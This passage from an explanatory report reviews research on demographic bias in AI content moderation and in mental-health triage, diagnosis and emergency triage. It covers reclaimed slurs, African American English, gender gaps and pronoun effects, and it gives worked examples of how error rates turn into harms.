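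These tweets had no correct labels, and some of the gaps could reflect real differences in content, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained a particular word. Among tweets with "bitch", one classifier still predicted hate speech 2.7 times as often for Black-aligned language. Among tweets with the form of the n-word that ends in "a", another predicted hate speech slightly less often for Black-aligned language (57.8% against 64.5%). A lower rate is appropriate because the word is more likely to be an insult when an outsider uses it, but a classifier that labels more than half of the Black-aligned tweets as hateful is still unusable for moderation.

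Annotators' prejudices can lead to both wrongly flagged posts and missed abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research in which annotators with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels would silence Black users and fail to protect them.

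### Has the gap closed?

Not entirely. Large language models can use context that the 2019 classifiers ignored, but they still often misread reclaimed slurs, especially the n-word.

Jigsaw is retiring Perspective, and platforms are moving to language models, many of which take the platform's rules as part of the prompt. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 posts containing the n-word, a homophobic slur or "bitch". At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory.

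The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across all three words, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did best on "bitch" and worst on the n-word, where nearly all scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

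The scores may be low partly because the annotators had to assume that each author belonged to the group. A model that didn't make this assumption could label posts differently even if it was good at recognizing reclaimed language. That can't excuse the results of WildGuard, a moderation model that flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one as harmful. WildGuard's developers designed it to screen chatbot conversations, but a platform that used it on posts like these would remove almost all of them.

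Models also differ in how they treat slurs in positive sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service flagged sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people", while other systems judged them by their positive meaning.

None of these experiments compares harmless AAE posts with harmless posts in General American English, so they provide no current figures to compare with the 46% and 9% from 2019. The closest recent evidence is that emotion classifiers still falsely detect anger more often in AAE.

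#### When the system knows who is speaking

Thomas Davidson, who led the study of five datasets, has since tested whether models use a speaker's identity. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (2025), Davidson gave models a hate speech policy and had them judge simulated posts that varied in slurs, user demographics and other details. The larger models' decisions were close to those of 1,854 people, but demographic biases remained, particularly in smaller models. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o's judgments of racist language and reclaimed slurs depended on the speaker's race, much as human annotators' did.

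Judging the same post differently depending on the author's race is often right when the post contains a reclaimed slur, because the word means something different when an outsider uses it. A simple swap test would still count this as bias. A platform that moderated this way would also have to know or guess each user's race. If it guessed from profile pictures, a Black user with a cartoon picture might lose posts that stay up for a Black friend with a photograph, and a harasser could avoid removal by using a photograph of a Black person.

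### Abuse of women

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) varied the group a sentence targeted rather than its speaker. They filled in each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups in turn, such as women, Muslims and trans people. Four current models, including DeepSeek Flash and Tencent's Hy4 Preview, labelled each sentence as hateful or not.

All four models had a balanced accuracy above 95%, but Hy4 missed about 10% of the hateful sentences about women and about 1.5% of the same sentences when they were about other groups. DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 percentage points. Researchers reported the same weakness in older classifiers in 2021, so the gap has persisted for sentences about women.

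Hy4's explanations suggest that it missed hate against women because it treated it as ordinary anger between two people. It described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. It made this kind of switch in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed hate against women but caught it against another group.

The models' judgements are partly defensible. "Woman" is the usual word for an adult female, so "I'm going to murder that woman" may not indicate why the speaker is angry, while "that trans person" draws attention to a characteristic that the speaker could have left out. But this can't explain why Hy4 missed "Women are just so sickening", and a platform should remove a murder threat whether or not it counts as hate speech.

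Adding a definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic reduced Hy4's gap for women only slightly, from 8.3 to 6.7 points, and the change could be due to chance. The definition didn't mention immigrants, and Hy4 began to miss more hate against them, sometimes giving the omission as its reason.

One model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When Wang and Song compared only identical sentences, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points. Most of GLM's false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. The problem was again more the language of the Black community than the mention of Black people.

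### Moral judgements by pronoun

A moderation model often has to judge whether a complaint or accusation is reasonable. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) tested a related task, moral classification, in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They took 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", wrote 27 versions of each with different pronouns and gender markers, and asked nine models to classify each version as fair or unfair. They did not test decisions about removing content.

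Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate model, called sentences about non-binary people fair 29.5 percentage points more often than sentences about men, and sentences about women 9.3 points more often. All the other models also favoured women over men, by 2.4 to 14 points. Every model called sentences with "you" fair less often than sentences in the third person. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate "you" with confrontation, but they did not test this.

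The gender markers may have changed the meaning. "I, as a man, deserve a raise because I work hard" sounds as if the speaker thinks being a man is part of the reason. A model could reasonably find that less fair than the original, so comparing plain "he" and "she" would be a better test.

People naturally say "you ignored my report three times" when confronting someone and "he ignored my report three times" when telling others about it. If moderation models share the bias found in the results for "you", they would be harder on users who answer an abuser directly. Running the same pronoun changes through a moderation prompt would test this.

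### From error rates to removed posts

On a large platform, a difference of a few percentage points in wrongful removal rates affects many posts. In a hypothetical example, two groups each write 100,000 harmless posts, and the software wrongly removes 5% of group A's and 10% of group B's. Users can appeal to human reviewers, who restore 75% of the harmless posts they review.

| | Group A | Group B |
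|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Still removed if 20% of authors appeal | 4,250 | 8,500 |
| Still removed if 20% appeal in A but only 10% in B | 4,250 | 9,250 |
| Still removed if a human checks every removal | 1,250 | 2,500 |

If both groups appeal at the same rate, group B still loses twice as many posts. The gap widens if its members appeal less often because they expect to lose. Having reviewers check every removal works much better, but they would have to read 15,000 harmless posts as well as all the abusive ones the software caught. The result would also be worse for group B if the reviewers misread its dialect, as the annotators in 2019 may have done.

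A platform could save money by sending only the difficult cases to people. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2025) asked people and six reasoning models which of two posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning. But for individual decisions, the correlation between the time people took and the length of a model's reasoning was only 0.15 to 0.19.

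A model's uncertainty is a poor guide to bias, because a model can be confident when it is wrong. In Wang and Song's test, 84% of one model's errors came with a reported confidence of at least 90%. If moderation software labels friendly profanity as abuse with high confidence, those posts may never reach a human reviewer.

### The cost of leniency

Making moderation software more lenient can reduce wrongful removals, but it risks letting more real abuse through. Chance and Chang made ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, more lenient by adding a statement to its policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model didn't get better at telling the two apart. It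 had been flagging too many reclaimed uses, so lowering the probabilities for both kinds of use improved its F1 score.

Now suppose the platform raises its threshold for everyone and halves both false positive rates. Before any appeals, this saves 7,500 harmless posts from removal. If there are also 2,000 abusive posts and the share the software misses rises from 20% to 35%, another 300 stay up. Saving 25 harmless posts for each additional abusive one may be a good trade if the abusive posts are insults, but it would be a terrible one if they were threats.

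Lenient moderation may harm the same people it helps. A rule that always allows the n-word would protect Black users' conversations with friends, but it would also let a white user send them the word as an insult. Davidson and colleagues raised this case in 2019 and had no general answer. As with friendly teasing, reading the rest of the exchange would help more than setting a new threshold.

### What platforms and regulators disclose

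Platforms' headline figures mostly count removals. Al Jazeera's *Why do AI models struggle with online hate speech detection?* reports that Meta removed 2.6 million hateful posts from Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025, down from 13.2 million a year earlier, as it relied less on automatic detection and more on user reports. The drop could reflect fewer wrongful removals, more abuse left up, or both. TikTok said it had removed 96.3% of hate speech before anyone reported it, but that figure presumably excludes hate speech that nobody found. These figures don't include error rates, either overall or by demographic group.

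Companies that sell moderation software also disclose little. Of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues examined, only Amazon's gave information about the type of model, and Microsoft's did not give the model's version or date either. A platform that buys such a service would itself have to measure errors by demographic group.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break down accuracy by official EU language. The Act doesn't require a breakdown by dialect, race or gender. African American English (AAE) counts as English, so a serious disparity could be hidden in the average. If 5% of harmless English posts were in AAE, and 10% of those were wrongly flagged compared with 5% of the others, the platform would report a false positive rate of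 5.25%.

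## Mental-health triage and support

Suppose that a few months after the complaint, the employee writes to a counselling service: "I'm not sleeping, and I can't see the point of going in any more." The service has to decide whether the employee needs help, what kind and how soon. Language models can now do parts of this triage, such as sorting messages by urgency, suggesting a diagnosis or writing the reply.

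A system can miss a person's distress, so nobody calls them back. It can exaggerate the distress and send a patient with stomach pain to a psychiatrist. It can also recognise the distress but respond less warmly, or recommend a worse treatment, than it would for someone else. You can't distinguish these failures by counting referrals. In this invented example, a service receives 1,000 messages from each of two groups and calls back everyone the software flags.

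| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in crisis | 100 | 100 |
| – software flags them | 90 | 70 |
| – software misses them | 10 | 30 |
| People not in crisis | 900 | 900 |
| – software flags them anyway | 45 | 90 |
| Calls made | 135 | 160 |

Group B gets more calls, but three times as many of its members in crisis hear nothing.

### Missed distress

Missing a suicidal message is the worst of these errors, but there is little direct evidence on whether AI systems do so more often for some groups. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found gender and racial bias in classifiers that predict depression. Emotion classifiers also miss more of the moods men tag on their own posts, but this doesn't show that they would miss more men in crisis.

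*Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that depressed men often show irritability, aggression or substance use, while the usual screening tools look for sadness and hopelessness. This mismatch may also make depression in men hard to spot, since software could correctly label a man's message "angry" and still overlook that he needs help.

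*Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models' recognition of veteran suicide risk* compares three chatbots with human mental-health providers. ChatGPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran, whereas the other two chatbots recommended outpatient treatment on average. A service that followed ChatGPT-4o's recommendations would treat everyone alike, but it would not have enough hospital beds. The researchers couldn't balance gender and race across the cases, so the results can't show whether the chatbots were biased.

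### Referrals for a mental-health assessment

Researchers have studied referrals much more thoroughly. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases with common complaints such as chest or abdominal pain. Each case had one version with no social description and 23 that added one, such as the patient's race, income, housing or sexual orientation. The models answered four questions about each version, including whether the patient needed a mental-health assessment.

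This question produced the largest differences. GPT-4o was 73% more likely to recommend an assessment for homeless patients than for patients with no demographic description, and 41% more likely for transgender men. Qwen-2-72B was 36% more likely to recommend one for bisexual patients. Phi-3.5-mini, a small model, recommended assessments about 8% less often for Arab patients. By contrast, only two of the nine models showed significant differences in how urgent they rated the case, and the examples Omar and colleagues give are increases of about 3%.

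One possible reason is that the cases contained plenty of evidence about urgency, such as vital signs, but much less about the patient's state of mind. The models may have used the label to make up for the limited evidence, as they seem to do when they predict an emotion from an event alone.

The version of this research published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 was larger. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, it covered 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* reports that recommendations for mental-health assessments rose six- to sevenfold in some comparisons.

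In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* reports similar results for patients with digestive complaints. Across ten models, the odds of recommending an assessment were 1.49 times as high for low-income patients as for the control group, and 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients. If the models recommended an assessment for 20% of control patients, they would recommend one for about 27% of low-income patients and 29% of homeless Black patients.

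It is hard to say which patients are worse off. An extra assessment might find depression that nobody had noticed. But a doctor who reads "mental-health assessment indicated" beside a homeless patient's chest pain may take the pain less seriously, and a transgender patient may reasonably resent a psychiatric referral for a stomach complaint. These experiments used invented patients, so there was no independent record of who was distressed. They show that the label changed the recommendation, but not whether distress was missed in one group or exaggerated in another.

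### Diagnosis and treatment

To test diagnoses directly, McCalla and colleagues wrote 1,152 descriptions of patients with eating problems, varying the patients' gender, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Half described clear cases of anorexia, and half were ambiguous. Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, had to name the single most likely diagnosis.

In the clear cases, the models chose anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, the patient's race made a very large difference:

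| Patient | Depression | Anorexia |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Black | 62% | 15.6% |
| Latino or Latina | 71% | 7.4% |
| Asian | about 15% | 46.4% |

The figure for depression in Asian patients is derived from the overall totals. Patients described as poor also received more diagnoses of depression (46.1% against 40.4%) and fewer of anorexia. This is the clearest sign so far that a label matters most when the other evidence is weak. In cases like this, a model can detect that someone is unwell and still direct them to the wrong treatment.

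McCalla and colleagues write that Black patients were over six times more likely than white patients to get a diagnosis of depression. That figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages is 2.5.

The models diagnosed depression less often in Black men than in white men, so the higher average rate for Black patients comes entirely from Black women. No model diagnosed depression in any white woman in 720 answers, so the rate for white men must have been about 50%. The published odds ratio for Black men compared with white men is 0.48, which puts the rate at roughly a third for Black men and around nine in ten for Black women.

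A split between zero and nine in ten is suspiciously large for a change of one word. The paper gives two different samples of its ambiguous wording. In one, the patient still worries about gaining weight, while in the other, the patient denies any preoccupation with food and seems withdrawn, which sounds much more like depression. If white women had received one wording more often and Black women the other, the split would simply reflect the different symptoms. McCalla and colleagues state that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, and they have published all the descriptions, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, I would put more weight on the contrast between clear and ambiguous cases than on the exact percentages.

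*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on three versions of ten psychiatric cases. One version omitted the patient's race, one implied that the patient was African American, and one stated it. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist scored the 120 answers for bias. They found little bias in the diagnoses, but the models often proposed inferior treatments when the case stated or implied the patient's race. Gemini showed the least bias, and NewMes-15, a model adapted for medicine, showed the most.

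*Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias* reports that most diagnostic scores were 1.5 or below on a scale from 0 to 3.

With ten cases, four models and three versions, the 120 answers amount to one per combination. Language models often change a treatment plan when they receive the same prompt twice, so some of the differences between versions could be ordinary variation. The raters also compared the versions with one another, so they may have known which ones mentioned race. Repeating each prompt and hiding the version from the raters would make the result much more convincing.

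Some studies have found no significant differences between demographic groups. *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making* describes a study in which ChatGPT's treatment advice for depression did not differ significantly between blue-collar and white-collar workers. In earlier research, physicians tended to offer upper-class workers both psychotherapy and medication, but lower-class workers only medication. For mild depression, both versions of ChatGPT recommended psychotherapy, the guideline treatment, in at least 95% of cases, compared with 48% of physicians. When a model recommends the guideline treatment to nearly everyone, its advice can't vary much between groups. A systematic review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, also describes mixed results on race, including a study that found no significant difference in GPT-4's diagnostic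 accuracy.

### Warmth in the reply

Gabriel and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 answers some people with less empathy. Their experiment dates from early 2024 and the model is long out of date, but the design is still useful because they ran both a swap test and a comparison of real messages, and the two methods gave conflicting results.

The real messages came from mental-health forums on Reddit. GPT-4 predicted each writer's race from the text, then wrote replies. Classifiers scored every reply for three kinds of empathy: expressing warmth, showing understanding and asking about the writer's experience. Replies to writers labeled Black scored 2% to 15% lower than replies to writers labeled white or of unknown race, depending on the prompt. For writers labeled Asian, the scores were 5% to 17% lower.

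For the swap test, the researchers took 11 posts that gave no hint of the writer's identity and added an identity, either openly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or indirectly, for example by mentioning natural hair. The published scores average 0.50 for GPT-4's replies to Black writers and 0.51 for its replies to white writers. When members of the public answered the same posts, the averages were 0.41 and 0.46.

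Race itself therefore had little effect on GPT-4's responses, and the gap on real posts probably came mostly from the posts themselves. Black and white writers may have raised different problems or written in different ways. It would still be unfair if GPT-4's responses were less warm because of a dialect, but there may be nothing to correct if they were less warm because some posts asked a practical question. Comparing posts on the same topic would help separate these explanations, though the sample included only 47 posts by writers whom GPT-4 classified as white.

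Gabriel and colleagues also told GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account. This was the only prompt without a significant gap between racial groups, but it did not work reliably for the other models.

A reply can score lower than another and still be warm. Two clinical psychologists who didn't know the source of each answer rated GPT-4's answers as warmer than those of other Reddit users, and 48% better at encouraging people to change. But one of them found GPT-4 too direct. A model that gives warmer answers than Reddit users do could still respond less warmly to some people than to others, as the gaps Fang and colleagues found between advice to men and women also suggest.

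### Evidence from physical symptoms

The most detailed audits of AI triage cover emergency medicine. They deal mainly with physical complaints, so they are only indirect evidence about how AI judges distress, but they show how bias can arise in judging urgency.

*Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes, changing only the patient's age and gender. Each model answered every version 30 times. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency room.

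| Model | Man, 25 | Woman, 25 | Man, 65 | Woman, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

Wong attributes the gap to the models' diagnoses. For young women, the models tended to diagnose idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure in the skull that is five to nine times as common in women as in men. For men, they more often mentioned a possible tumour. They recommended an ordinary appointment for the first condition and the emergency room for the second, although both can need urgent investigation.

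This can't be the full explanation. Claude mentioned the same condition for every 25-year-old man, but usually listed a tumour as well. It diagnosed the condition in 87% of 38-year-old women and still sent all of them to the emergency room. The experiment tested only one set of symptoms and didn't compare the results with a doctor's judgement, and some of the "appointments" came with advice to hurry. Still, a similar process could affect mental-health triage. If a model settles on "work stress" for one person and considers depression for another, it may give the same complaint different priority without rating one person's suffering as less severe.

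In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used real emergency records from a Boston hospital to make 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Five models assigned each case one of five levels of urgency. The two cases in a pair received different levels 10% to 44% of the time, depending on the model.

Most of these differences are probably noise. When Young and Matthews removed names, ages and genders, which should have made the two cases in each pair identical, DeepSeek-V3.1 still gave different answers in 11.9% of pairs, almost the same as the 12.0% with names and genders included. The direction of the changes is more informative. With gender visible, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent than the man 2.15 times as often as the reverse, and this ratio fell to 1.00 when gender was removed.

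DeepSeek disadvantaged the woman in about 8.2% of pairs and the man in about 3.8%, a net gap of 4.4 percentage points. The net gap for Gemini 3 Flash was about 1.7 points. The other three models had little or no bias against women.

Psychiatric complaints were not among the worst affected, although Young and Matthews had expected them to be. DeepSeek's ratio was 9.1 for chest pain but 1.45 for psychiatric complaints, and Gemini's ratios were 4.8 and 1.2. These results suggest that the vaguest complaints do not always produce the most bias. For chest pain, the models may have learned a specific association between men and heart attacks.

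Instructing the models to be fair did not work reliably. Telling them to ignore demographics had no effect on how often Gemini changed its answer, but raised the rate for GPT-4.1 Nano from 9.9% to 38.1%.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a model to imitate nurses' recorded decisions in Bordeaux, then swapped the patient's sex. The net gap against women was 1.1 percentage points, and 2.2 points with American records. These gaps are close to Gemini's. They suggest that human records contain a small bias that a model can learn, although the researchers stress that they tested written records, not nurses at work.

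### When a patient's group matters

The rule that identity should make no difference is harder to apply in medicine, because some group differences are real and relevant to care. Guerra-Adames and colleagues count a difference as bias only if it has no clinical justification. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* sorts its questions by whether the patient's identity should affect care. Identity should make no difference to a diagnosis of histrionic personality disorder, for example, but it may matter when a trans woman asks about treatment for hair loss.

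A fact can also be relevant to one decision but not another. In Wong's experiment, gender is legitimate evidence about which condition a patient has, but if both conditions need quick investigation, it is poor evidence about whether she can wait. Young and Matthews cite a study of 95,055 psychiatric hospital stays in Ontario, in which women had a higher risk of self-harm after discharge than men and a lower risk of death. A follow-up plan could reasonably take these differences into account, but they would not justify believing a woman less when she says she is in danger.

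Culture can matter even more. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (Sakai, An et al., 2025) reviews research in which people in many East Asian settings tend to report depression through fatigue, pain or poor sleep, while people in Western settings more often report low mood. In one study, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms, compared with 13% of white Australians. A system that relies on the word "sad" would apply the same rule to both groups but miss far more of the Malaysian Chinese patients.

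Sakai and colleagues tested whether five models reproduced this pattern by prompting them to choose symptoms for a depressed person from each of six countries. With English prompts, only 3 of 30 combinations of model and prompt matched the clinical research. Prompts in Japanese, Chinese or Hindi improved some models' results but made no significant difference overall.

A service can ask everybody about both sleep and mood, so it may not need to tell the model where a patient comes from. Many Malaysian Chinese patients do report sadness. The employee's message already mentions sleeplessness and a loss of purpose, so nationality adds little. Group averages are most useful for deciding which questions to ask, and it is riskier to use them in place of a patient's answers.

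Which facts a model should ignore depends on the task. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) told ten models to ignore race, income, housing and psychiatric history when judging how urgently a child needed emergency care, unless the case stated that they changed the urgency. One general model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its answer in 16% of tests when a single phrase about one of these facts was added. Fine-tuning on triage cases reduced this to 5%. Ignoring psychiatric history makes sense for a child with a broken arm, but an earlier suicide attempt may be the most important fact about a teenager who talks about wanting to disappear. The fine-tuned model hasn't learned this distinction, because Aljohani and colleagues left cases dominated by behavioural problems out of its fine-tuning data.

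### From written cases to patients

Language models are already in clinical use. Gabriel and colleagues mention pilots at NYU Langone, Dana-Farber and Britain's National Health Service, though not all concern mental health. McCalla and colleagues cite trials in which the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa reduced depression and anxiety. There have also been serious failures, such as when a chatbot called Tessa advised people with eating disorders to diet.

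None of this evidence shows whether AI triage helps or harms some groups more than others. A trial could show an average improvement even if one group didn't benefit. McCalla and colleagues cite an analysis in which bias was among the most common harms in recorded AI health incidents, but many incidents apparently went unreported.

Written cases also leave out much of what a clinician uses. Young and Matthews note that their cases omit the patient's appearance, mood, mental state and ability to walk, and anything a companion might say. These details could correct a stereotype, because a nurse who sees someone trembling doesn't have to guess. They could also introduce new errors, since faces, voices and dialects also prompt biased judgments. A chatbot can ask further questions, which most of these experiments did not allow.

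Young and Matthews compared the models' ratings with one real outcome, admission to hospital. Among patients whom DeepSeek rated equally urgent, women's and men's admission rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Yet the same model tended to rate a patient as less urgent when the description was changed from a man to a woman. These findings can both be true because the first comes from comparing different patients and the second from comparing two versions of the same patient. Admission is also an imperfect standard. Doctors decide whom to admit, and if they underestimate women's illnesses, a model that does the same will look accurate.

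These studies don't make even that comparison for mental health. A service hears mostly from the people it calls back, but it could make the comparison by following up a random sample of the people its software did not flag, asking how they are, and comparing the answers by group.
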